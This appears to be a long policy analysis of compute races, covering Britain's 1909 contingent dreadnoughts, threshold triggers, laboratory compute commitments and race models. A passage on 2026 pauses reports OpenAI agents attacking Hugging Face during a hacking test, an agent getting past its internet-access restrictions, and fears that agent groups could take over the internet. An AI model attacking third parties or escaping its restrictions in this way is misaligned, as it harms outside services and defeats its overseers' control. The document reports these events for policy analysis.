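McKenna told the Commons that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building, and an opposition member read his words back to him a year later (Hansard, 1910). The opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, made a more alarming forecast that in December 1910 Britain would have ten dreadnoughts and Germany thirteen (The Spectator, 1909).

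The cabinet was split. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill opposed a large programme, while the admirals threatened to resign if they didn't get one. The government committed to building four dreadnoughts, and four more if German progress required them. With the extra four, Britain would have 20 dreadnoughts in 1912 instead of 16.

The best part of this plan was its timing. The Admiralty could order the contingent ships as late as July and still have them ready by March 1912, so the government could collect four more months of evidence without delaying them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, used this argument against a motion of censure. According to a cable preserved in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, he said the opposition should have waited until July, when Parliament would know more.

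The condition was the weak part of the plan because nobody had said how many German ships, at what stage of construction, would make Britain order the extra four. The Spectator (1909) objected to the plan's indefiniteness and the following week called the condition "merely a matter of form".

McKenna announced on 26 July that Britain would build all eight. His speech, in Hansard's *Shipbuilding naval policy*, gave reasons that went well beyond German acceleration. Italy and Austria had each announced four large ships. Britain had laid down eight such ships in three years and Germany eleven, and he said Britain would lose its superiority in 10 or 15 years if that went on. When asked whether Germany had kept to its timetable, he cited one ship it had started early. He also said the figures gave no ground for alarm in 1909. Arthur Lee, for the opposition, pointed out that the government had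 made the ships contingent on German acceleration and now wouldn't say how much Germany had accelerated.

| Forecast or result for spring 1912 | German dreadnoughts |
|---|---|
| Expected from the published timetable | 13 |
| Feared after the early orders | 17 |
| Thought possible at worst | 21 |
| Actual number | 10 |

In late March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, admitted that Germany had promised contracts to two yards early, the previous autumn. He said that he had wanted a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after the official date of 1 April. He was right that the ships would not be early. According to Seligmann, German yards took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship whatever the starting date, partly because a near-monopoly supplied the armour plate and usually delivered it late. Design changes and failed inspections added to the delay.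 The Admiralty had studied the gun works and shipyards closely but largely missed the armour. Counting Huawei's processors without its memory chips repeats the mistake of overlooking a component that can hold up production.

The British condition therefore relied on a genuine warning sign that did not lead to the expected harm. State A could make a similar error if it treated an early land purchase or power contract as proof that a data centre would open early. It would do better to tie the trigger to whatever limits the rival's output. The limiting factor can change, however, and the British were right that it had once been gun turrets.

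The British also had trouble using reassuring evidence. According to another cable in Papers Past, Grey told the Commons that Germany had given a definite verbal declaration that it would have 13 dreadnoughts, and he thought this removed the most extreme fears. But Tirpitz had already done something he had denied doing, so the admirals no longer trusted his word. The head of the navy, Sir John Fisher, wanted a large margin to allow for lying. This was reasonable after a broken assurance, but it left Germany with almost no way to show that the forecast was too high.

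By the government's count, Britain would have had 16 dreadnoughts in 1912 without the four contingent ships. Germany actually had ten, so Britain would still have had a 60% lead, the level Churchill later adopted as his standard. Ministers couldn't have known this in July 1909, and the extra ships would last long enough to be useful later. But Grey had said that the four would not count towards the next year's programme, so the government had ruled out treating them as ships it would have built anyway.

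### Churchill's standard of 1912

Churchill, who had resisted the large programme in 1909, was running the navy by 1912. On 18 March he gave Parliament a much more exact rule, printed in Hansard's *Navy estimates 1912 13*. Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany as long as Germany built only what its existing law prescribed. For every additional German ship, Britain would build two, a ratio known as two keels to one.

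Ships come whole, like data centres, so Churchill translated these ratios into yearly programmes.

| German programme over six years | German ships | British ships | British ships in each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 12 | 21 | 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 |
| Two additional ships | 14 | 25 | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Three additional ships | 15 | 27 | 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 |

Churchill rejected two keels to one as a general standard because Britain still had a large advantage in older battleships. He wanted a steeper response to German additions because each new German dreadnought made those older ships less valuable. Even so, in Hansard's *Navy estimates 1912 13 progress*, a member congratulated him on accepting two keels to one, "at least in principle", an example of how easily people drop a rule's conditions when they repeat it.

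The rule also applied to reductions. If Germany built none of the three ships Churchill expected in 1913, Britain would drop five of its own. He stressed that this needed no negotiation and did not restrict either government. Germany never took up this "holiday", but Britain lost nothing by offering it.

In a 1985 proposal quoted by Downs and Rocke, the American physicist Richard Garwin suggested a bolder version for nuclear weapons. The United States would temporarily take half its existing forces out of use, sending half its submarines to the Antarctic and piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos. It would make the reduction permanent if the Soviet Union followed within six weeks. State A could do something similar on a small scale by leaving a finished data centre switched off for two quarters, and for longer if State B did the same. Satellite images can show whether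 cooling towers are running, but State B might still suspect that State A had failed to get the chips.

Churchill's rule of building two ships for each one Germany added amounts to a gain of 2 in Richardson's model. A race with that gain settles only if the other side answers each extra ship with less than half a ship. Churchill was in effect betting that Germany could not afford to answer more strongly than that. He told Parliament that the slowly growing cost of maintaining a large fleet might sooner or later hold back German construction. A state that isn't confident of outlasting its rival should be wary of copying the two-to-one rule.

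The results were reasonably good by Churchill's own measure. He confirmed in Hansard (1913) that Britain would have its 60% superiority in completed dreadnoughts on 31 March 1913. The Spectator reports him saying that the two governments practically agreed on the proportion between their fleets for the next few years, without having made a bargain. By then the race had already been expensive. The International Churchill Society (2015) reports that Britain launched 29 capital ships and Germany 17 between 1908 and 1912, and that Germany's naval budget nearly doubled while Britain's grew by over 40%.

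Churchill could apply his rule because Germany published its programme and dreadnoughts were easy to count. State A has neither advantage with compute. It could still use a similar rule by naming a normal programme for State B, say one block a year, and deciding in advance what it would build for each block above that number and cancel for each block below it.

### Preparing without building

Churchill argued that it was wasteful to build a ship before the navy needed it. A battleship began to go out of date the day its design was fixed, and nearly three years of its short useful life passed before it was finished. AI chips go out of date even faster, but sites and power connections can take years to obtain and lose value much more slowly. State A can therefore prepare sites and power early and buy the chips only if a stated condition is met. This is a *contingent commitment* to capacity.

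In an invented example, full capacity costs 100, including 30 for prepared sites and power. State A thinks there is a 0.3 chance it will need the capacity. If it waits and then needs the capacity, it also suffers a loss from the delay.

| Policy | Cost if needed | Cost if not needed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 + loss from delay | 0 | 30 + 0.3 × loss from delay |
| Prepare | 100 | 30 | 51 |
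| Build at once | 100 | 100 − commercial recovery | 100 − 0.7 × commercial recovery |

Preparing costs 30 for certain and another 70 with probability 0.3, for an expected cost of 51. Waiting has a higher expected cost than preparing if the loss from delay is over 70. Building at once has a lower expected cost than preparing if State A can recover over 70 from commercial customers when it turns out not to need the capacity.

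The threshold of 70 for the loss from delay depends on the chance of need. If that chance is 0.5, preparing beats waiting once the loss exceeds 30, and if it is 0.1, the loss has to exceed 270. The threshold of 70 for commercial recovery is the amount State A still has to spend after preparing, so it stays the same whatever the chance of need. An official's claim that the threat is growing is therefore a reason to prepare, but not to build before the capacity is needed.

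Commercial demand can determine whether to build or prepare, even without an assessment of the threat. When customers will pay for most of a data centre, firms build it themselves, and the government has little need to hold capacity in reserve. Preparing becomes more attractive than building when the market is weak.

The example favours waiting or building over preparing by giving unused preparations no resale value, although a site with a power connection may be easy to sell. If State A could get back 20, the expected cost of preparing would fall to 37, and preparing would beat waiting once the loss from delay exceeded about 23. But the example also favours preparing by assuming that a prepared state suffers no delay. If finishing the capacity still took long enough to cause a loss of 20, the expected cost of preparing would be 57, and State A would need to recover only about 61 from unneeded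 capacity for building at once to be cheaper.

State A also has to be able to get the chips. In August 1909 a speaker in the Commons warned that putting off the contingent ships until April 1910 would crowd the shipyards and delay other urgent work (Hansard, 1909). Similarly, an empty hall with a power connection is of little use if every chip factory is fully booked, so a contingent commitment may also need an option to buy chips, with the price of that option included in the 30.

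Preparation also lets State A set a higher threshold for responding. If building new capacity takes 18 months, State A may have to start as soon as it sees the first images of its rival's construction site. If prepared sites cut that time to six months, it can wait up to a year for more evidence and still finish by the same date.

### How thresholds fail

A rival can keep its build-up just below the threshold. Suppose State B opens two blocks a year instead of one, with quarters in between when it opens none. Its four-quarter average settles at 0.5 million H100e and never reaches State A's trigger of 0.55 million. After three years, State B has 2.4 million H100e more than its usual pace would have given it.

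State A can deal with this by also keeping a running total of what State B builds beyond its usual 0.3 million a quarter. If the count begins just after a block opens, an early block can raise the total by at most 0.6 million, and the quiet quarters that follow bring it back down. An early block would therefore not set off a trigger at 1 million, but the doubled programme would do so in the fourth quarter and the second yearly block in the sixth. The method needs a good estimate of the usual pace. If that pace is really 0.35 million, the total rises by 0.2 million a year and can set off the trigger even though State B has not changed its pace.

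State A will need to revise its estimate of the usual pace as the whole market grows, but a patient rival can exploit these revisions. Suppose that each year State A sets its threshold 0.25 million above State B's average for the previous year. State B could raise its average from 0.3 million to 0.5, 0.7 and then 0.9 million, tripling its pace in three years without crossing the threshold. State A should let the threshold rise with world sales of AI compute but not with State B's own growth, for example by setting it at a fixed share of new compute worldwide.

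State B can also evade a threshold gradually by exploiting its definitions. If State A counts only sites above a certain size, State B can split a campus into several smaller sites. If it counts only chips inside State B's borders, State B's firms can rent more abroad. Such changes often have commercial reasons, so each may look innocent by itself. A separate annual estimate of all the compute State B can use would show whether the trigger's measure is missing a growing share of it.

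Leaders can also ignore the trigger. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) analyzes a repeated version of Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which each state holds back until the other arms. Even aggressive states may show restraint because they fear starting a race. But if more states are the kind that never arm, aggressive states expect to get away with building and become more likely to try it. The same logic suggests that letting State B cross the line without consequence makes the next crossing more likely.

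Leaders can also respond before the condition is met. This looked likely in Britain from the start, because ministers had more to fear from missing a threat than from wasting money. The government had also announced its contingent ships without funding them. It had to ask for a supplementary £689,100 in March 1910, and McKenna introduced the request by reminding members of the July decision (Hansard, 1910).

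State A could write its rule so that crossing the threshold requires a decision rather than automatically triggering an order for chips. A named official would have to either build the prepared capacity by a fixed date, with money already approved, or explain in writing why the evidence no longer justified it. Building before the threshold is crossed would also require a written explanation. Leaders could then correct a bad threshold, but they would have to admit that they were changing the rule.

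## Setting a laboratory's own compute purchases

An AI laboratory whose rival adds compute faces the same question as State A, but a wrong answer can bankrupt it. It usually has to commit to renting capacity a year or two before it knows how many customers it will have. The prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, shows how much one laboratory has promised to pay and how much of that it can still change.

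### What the contracts leave adjustable

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the terms of the main contracts. Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies, and SpaceXAI is the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

| Supplier | Amount and term | What Anthropic can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent on five-year leases | Nothing, except after a default |
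| Google | At least $114.5 billion to July 2033 | Nothing, unless Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion to April 2036 | Nothing, unless Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to May 2033 | It can drop batches that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion into 2033 | It pays only for capacity that arrives, and can leave if Nscale misses its targets |
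| Lambda | About $41.3 billion into 2034 | It can cancel $34.9 billion if Lambda fails to lease a site in time |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | It can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic must pay the minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the machines. Staged delivery gives it some protection, because a late supplier gets less money. Google has a similar right as a customer of SpaceX. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, if the capacity comes late, Google can leave after a month's grace or take fewer chips for a lower fee. But these rights apply only when the supplier fails, so they don't help a laboratory that gets its data centres on time but has too few customers.

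The SpaceXAI contract comes closest to a true option. It began in May 2026 at $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). It has since grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, Anthropic can leave by giving three months' notice, which would cost about $9 billion. But SpaceXAI, which sells a competing model, Grok, can leave on the same terms, so a rival could take back a large part of Anthropic's capacity within three months.

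In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). The company expects $451.6 billion of the total to fall due before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). It may also pay $150–175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment (National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026).

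It is less clear how much of the total Anthropic could cancel. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (International Business Times UK, 2026) cites a Reuters calculation from September that about 80% of an earlier figure of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic's customers have committed to much less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, although the company now offers discounts to those who sign for several years.

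OpenAI's filing for its own share sale is confidential, so outsiders cannot see a comparable list. Its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI reports an internal forecast that OpenAI's capacity will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and since late that year it has signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

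### How much to commit

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory must decide now how much compute to buy for a future year, when demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100 units. Each unit costs 1 and earns 2 if a customer uses it, so one more unit makes a profit of 1 if it is needed and loses 1 if it isn't. The laboratory should keep adding units until the two outcomes are equally likely, which happens at 70. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

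Rivals make a shortage more expensive, because customers the laboratory can't serve can go elsewhere. If each unit of unmet demand also costs the laboratory 2 in future business, an extra unit of compute gains 3 when it is needed and still loses 1 when it isn't. The extra unit is then worth buying as long as the chance of needing it is above one in four, and the best commitment rises to 85.

But if demand is only 40, revenue is 80, and a laboratory that has committed to 85 units cannot pay for them all. If it has no reserves and must survive the worst case, it can commit to at most 80 units.

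| Commitment | Expected profit | Expected loss of future business | Expected result | Profit if demand is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 10 |
| 80 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 46.7 | 0 |
| 85 | 51.3 | 3.8 | 47.5 | −5 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 | −20 |

Here the laboratory gives up less than 1 in expected results to be sure of surviving. It would give up far more if competition cut the price from 2 to 1.5. The best commitment would fall only slightly, to 83, but revenue in the worst case would be only 60, so the laboratory could safely commit to only 60. Its expected result would drop from about 14 to −2. Anthropic's prospectus lists being forced to cut prices among the company's risks.

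A rival's build-up can be a reason for a laboratory to buy less compute. Suppose the rival's new data centre takes 10 units of demand from the laboratory in every case, leaving demand between 30 and 90. At the original price, the best commitment falls from 85 to 75 and the survivable commitment from 80 to 60. A laboratory that matched the rival's block for fear of losing customers would take on fixed costs just as it became less able to pay them. A government doesn't have this problem, because its tax revenue doesn't fall when a foreign data centre opens.

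Flexible contracts let a laboratory plan for growth with less risk to its survival. Suppose the laboratory commits to 40 units, pays 0.2 each to reserve another 60, and pays another 0.9 for each reserved unit it uses. It can then serve every customer, with an expected profit of 61 and a worst-case profit of 28. This is a better deal than a fixed commitment of 80 units as long as the reservation costs less than about 0.44 per unit. But the supplier takes on the risk, and will charge a lot for it if all its laboratory customers are likely to cut back at the same time.

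The laboratory could also cover shortages by renting at short notice. If extra compute were always available for 1.5 a unit, the laboratory would commit to only 60 units and rent the rest when needed. But several laboratories may want that compute in the same months, and some may get none.

### What executives say and do

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same trade-off on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve. If he bought compute for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion came in, he said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. If the growth came a year late, that would also be ruinous, so he accepted some risk of having too little compute.

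The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that extra compute is worth more when a competitor is buying a trillion dollars' worth. Amodei conceded some gain but replied that such a competitor might go bankrupt first. He also argued that research spending has diminishing returns. If a laboratory raised research's share of its compute from 50% to 70%, research would get 1.4 times as much compute. By the formula of Mertens and colleagues, that would raise a model's exam score from 50% to about 53%.

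A laboratory can also adjust how much compute it uses for research when its demand forecast is wrong. In Amodei's simplified account, a laboratory pays $100 billion for compute, uses half to serve customers who bring in $150 billion, and trains new models on the rest. If demand is lower than forecast, more of the compute goes to research and the laboratory may lose money. If demand is higher, less goes to research and profits rise.

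The earlier example treats unsold compute as worthless. If each unsold unit instead provides 0.5 of research value, the best commitment rises from 85 to 91. The survivable commitment stays at 80, because a better model next year brings in no revenue to pay this year's compute bill. A laboratory that values research more therefore has a stronger reason to buy more compute than it can safely afford.

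In an interview with Andrew Ross Sorkin two months earlier, Amodei had accused some unnamed competitors of taking reckless financial risks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. He said Anthropic wanted to buy only what it could pay for even in a "10th percentile" scenario. This rule is looser than planning for the worst case. In the example, demand falls below 46 only 10% of the time, so the laboratory could commit to buying up to 92 under the rule. If it bought its preferred 85, it would run out of money about 4% of the time.

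Executives with large profits from other businesses worry more about buying too little. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that under-investing was dramatically riskier than over-investing, partly because Google could find other uses for the infrastructure. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought spending too little was the greater risk.

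Google and Meta can buy more compute than Amodei without expecting more demand than he does. Their advertising revenue would cover the bills in a bad year, so neither has to stop at 80, and both can use surplus chips for advertising. A laboratory would need income like theirs for the same purchases to make sense.

Anthropic erred in 2026 by buying too little compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to the prospectus, such compute usually costs more per unit. The shortage doesn't prove that the original plan was bad, because in the example even a sensible commitment of 80 leaves some customers unserved a third of the time.

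The new commitments carry more risk. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, close to the $70.7 billion due by September 2027. From then until the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year, so Anthropic will need much more revenue or have to draw on its reserves. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and before its November share sale it expected to raise another $84.6 billion. If revenue stayed flat and compute were its only cost, these funds could cover the shortfall of $49 billion a year for about four years.

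Some of the risk also falls on other companies. According to Forkast, a special-purpose company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, and the senior debt that pays for them relies on Broadcom's credit. Anthropic's own bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. A partner's backing lets a laboratory commit to more compute than lenders would finance on its credit alone, but its failure would damage its suppliers too.

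### Choosing a pace separately

A laboratory, like a country in the RAND game, can add compute without hurrying its next model. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in commitments and announced that it had postponed training its next model.

The delay may cost little at first. Anthropic says its customers want more compute than it has, and less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving them. Chips freed from training could replace some of the expensive short-term rentals. The larger cost would come later, if a rival's next model were better and customers left while the minimum payments continued.

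Anthropic told investors that it must increase revenue quickly to meet its commitments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes from the prospectus that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. The post also concludes that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. This was partly wrong, because Anthropic delayed training on its own a month later, but a delay of a few weeks is much easier to sustain than one of a year.

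OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed failures of its own systems. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards.

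Anthropic's delay was different, since Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had caused it. The company postponed the start of training from November to January to improve its safeguards, and found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems in the meantime, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. None of these pauses depended on how much compute a rival had.

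### Whether the safety conditions work as thresholds

Both laboratories have written conditions about rivals into their safety policies. Such a condition works as a threshold only if outsiders can tell when a rival has met it. Ideally, someone other than the laboratory should judge whether it has been met.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic also promised to pause if the safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

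A significant lead is hard to verify, because the strongest models may be unreleased and each laboratory knows only its own. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has one. A more basic problem is that two equally advanced laboratories would both lack a lead, so under a policy like this neither would have to pause when the race was closest. Anthropic's delay in November shows that it can be more cautious than its policy requires, but a rival cannot count on that.

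Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which it has since promised to rewrite, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

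Outsiders can see a release, so this condition is easier to check than a lead. They may still disagree about which systems are high-risk and which safeguards are comparable, and OpenAI decides both. The requirement to stay more protective limits the damage, but if several developers had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

Amodei proposed a common pace in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he changed his mind about slowing down because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could get out of control. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger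 if developers used it for safety work.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal. Agreements among competitors raise legal difficulties and would need government support. Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he backed tighter limits on China's access to chips.

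Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the proposal but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed. Donald Trump, however, rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing's suspicion is understandable, since the proposal combines an invitation to cooperate with controls meant to keep China behind.

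The September essay gave no number for when a company should slow down. Amodei supplied one on 30 November, proposing that a much more capable model do no work on its successors for 60 to 90 days, except on safety. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. This is the easiest of the commitments to check because it has a fixed length and evaluators inside the company could confirm it. But Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and so have to wait, and it could use a partly trained version of a model before the 14 days begin.

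The 14-day wait is probably too short to matter much by itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it wholly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

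Amodei also wants a law that would let an agency block the training or use of models that exceed set capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to limits on compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but proposes no specific levels. Having an independent agency decide would remove the main weakness of the laboratories' own clauses. The agency would also have to test models before release, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

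## Telling the rival what would change the plan

State A's threshold can restrain State B only if State B knows about it. If State A publishes the rule, State B knows that building one block a year will bring no response but building three will. Publishing the rule discourages a rival that was hoping to build unopposed and reassures one that was building out of fear. Churchill published his standard for both reasons.

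Publishing the trigger also lets State B build right up to it. With the trigger at an average of 0.55 million H100e a quarter, State B can open two blocks a year without triggering a response. State A may also come to regret the promise. If a commercial boom pushes State B past the trigger, State A must either pay nearly $70 billion for a block it doesn't want or admit that it didn't mean what it said. A detailed rule can also expose intelligence methods. If State A promises to respond to unfinished buildings, for example, State B learns which stage of construction to hide.

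### Public thresholds, private warnings and vagueness

State A could instead say that it will respond to "excessive" building and leave State B to guess what that means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra block a year is worth 2 points to State B and two are worth 4. State B thinks the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.75 million. Each extra block of 0.9 million replaces a quiet quarter's 0.1 million, so one block raises State B's quarterly average from 0.3 to 0.5 million, and a second raises it to 0.7 million. State B would therefore estimate a 37.5% risk of a response if it adds one block and an 87.5% risk if it adds two.

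| What State B knows | If a response would cost it 6 points | If a response would cost it 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is at 0.55 million | One extra block | One extra block |
| The trigger is between 0.35 and 0.75 million | No extra blocks | Two extra blocks, which set off the response |

Vagueness works better against a rival that fears the response than against one willing to gamble. It also leaves a peaceful State B unable to be sure that its ordinary building won't trigger a response. State A could publish a lower trigger to rule out the second block, but would then have more false alarms.

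A private warning suits a single ambiguous site. State A can tell State B what it has seen, ask what the site is for, and explain what it will do if it gets no answer. Either government can then change course without embarrassment at home. But a private warning is easier for State B to doubt because State A can easily withdraw it, and State A's firms and allies can't plan around a rule they haven't been told about.

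State A can combine these methods by publishing the measure it watches, the level that would make it reconsider and the construction it would cancel if State B slowed down, then handling doubtful cases privately. It can also publish a threshold for State B's running total, so that two blocks a year would eventually trigger a response too. A laboratory has less freedom because competition authorities may treat a public promise to match a competitor's capacity as an attempt to coordinate with it.

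### When more information raises the danger

State A could also publish how strong its AI programme is, or ask State B to do the same. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine when such openness makes a race more dangerous.

In the paper's model, two states race to build a powerful technology. Each has a fixed capability, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus s. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. The paper calls η, which measures how much a state minds losing, *enmity*.

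The state with the better performance doesn't always win. Its probability of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in performance and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 5, 73% if m is 10 and over 99% if m is 50. Higher decisiveness usually means more danger, because a small sacrifice of safety then buys a large improvement in the odds.

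Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: neither state knows either side's capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when η is 0.9 and the better performer always wins the race.

| What each state knows | Risk if μ = 1.44 | Risk if μ = 2.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 20% | 0% |
| Only its own | 49% | 15% |
| Both | 49% | 28% |

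A state that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has little reason to cut safety, since it can't tell whether it needs to. If it knows only its own capability, it cuts safety when it is weak and fears being behind. The winner is then dangerous only when both states are weak, because otherwise the stronger, safer state wins.

When both capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap between them. A leader that is 0.9 or more ahead can choose complete safety. If its lead is only 0.18, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Two strong states can therefore be as reckless as two weak ones if their capabilities are close.

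This explains why openness does worse when capabilities vary widely. Doubling the range cuts the chance that both states fall below a given level to a quarter, but only about halves the chance that they are within a given distance of each other. For a fully decisive race, the paper states that public information is riskier than private information if

μ > ((η + 1)³ + η²) / (3η).

When η is 0.9, this condition requires μ to be above 2.84. That seems stricter than necessary, since the two risks are already equal under the paper's own safety formulas when μ is about 1.44.

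The result reverses as races become less decisive. Close rivals then gain less by cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful when capabilities are public. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. In the paper's simulation, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of about 6 and riskier above it. At 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, so openness can be riskier even in races that aren't close to winner-take-all.

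The danger also grows if the loser's system can cause a disaster. Each state then controls only part of the total risk and gets less protection from its own caution, so both cut safety further. This seems to fit two countries each running many powerful AI agents.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with past races. Sputnik made a close race public in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite less than four months later. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile gap as a case where secrecy did harm, because the United States wrongly believed it was far behind. They suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American build-up. This is doubtful because the United States knew by 1961 that it had about 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's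 four, yet it still expanded its force to more than 1,000 by 1965.

The model also leaves out the response State A is considering. It holds capabilities and budgets fixed, so a state that learns it is behind can cut safety but can't buy more chips. It also assumes that both states agree on how decisive the race is, but real governments disagree sharply about this.

The model supports openness about compute while the two sides' AI capabilities are far apart or a small lead brings little advantage. If they are nearly level and both expect automated AI research to decide the contest, revealing how close they are could make both hurry. Satellite images already show many large data centres, so State A can't keep the race secret by withholding its own chip count. It can more easily conceal what its best unreleased models can do, and in a close race, revealing that may be more dangerous than revealing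 the chip count.

### What inspectors can prove and what they expose

State B may not believe the figures State A publishes about itself, so a promise to hold back usually needs checking. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that checking is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but the same information can help a rival attack it. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reassures each side that the other isn't cheating, without leaving either too exposed to accept it.

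Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These contests account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq is the clearest example. Inspectors who could search anywhere for weapons could also learn how Saddam Hussein protected himself, and the United States wanted him out of power.

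Proving that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model might require giving inspectors access to its network, software and records. They could learn how the site's models work, how to steal them, or which cooling and power systems to sabotage. If the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is right that rivals plan to spoil each other's training runs, this is the information they need.

| What State A wants to know | How it can check | What the check exposes |
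|---|---|---|
| Where the large sites are and when they open | Satellite images, permits | Little that isn't already visible |
| How much power they use | Images of cooling equipment, grid records | The rough scale and timing of work |
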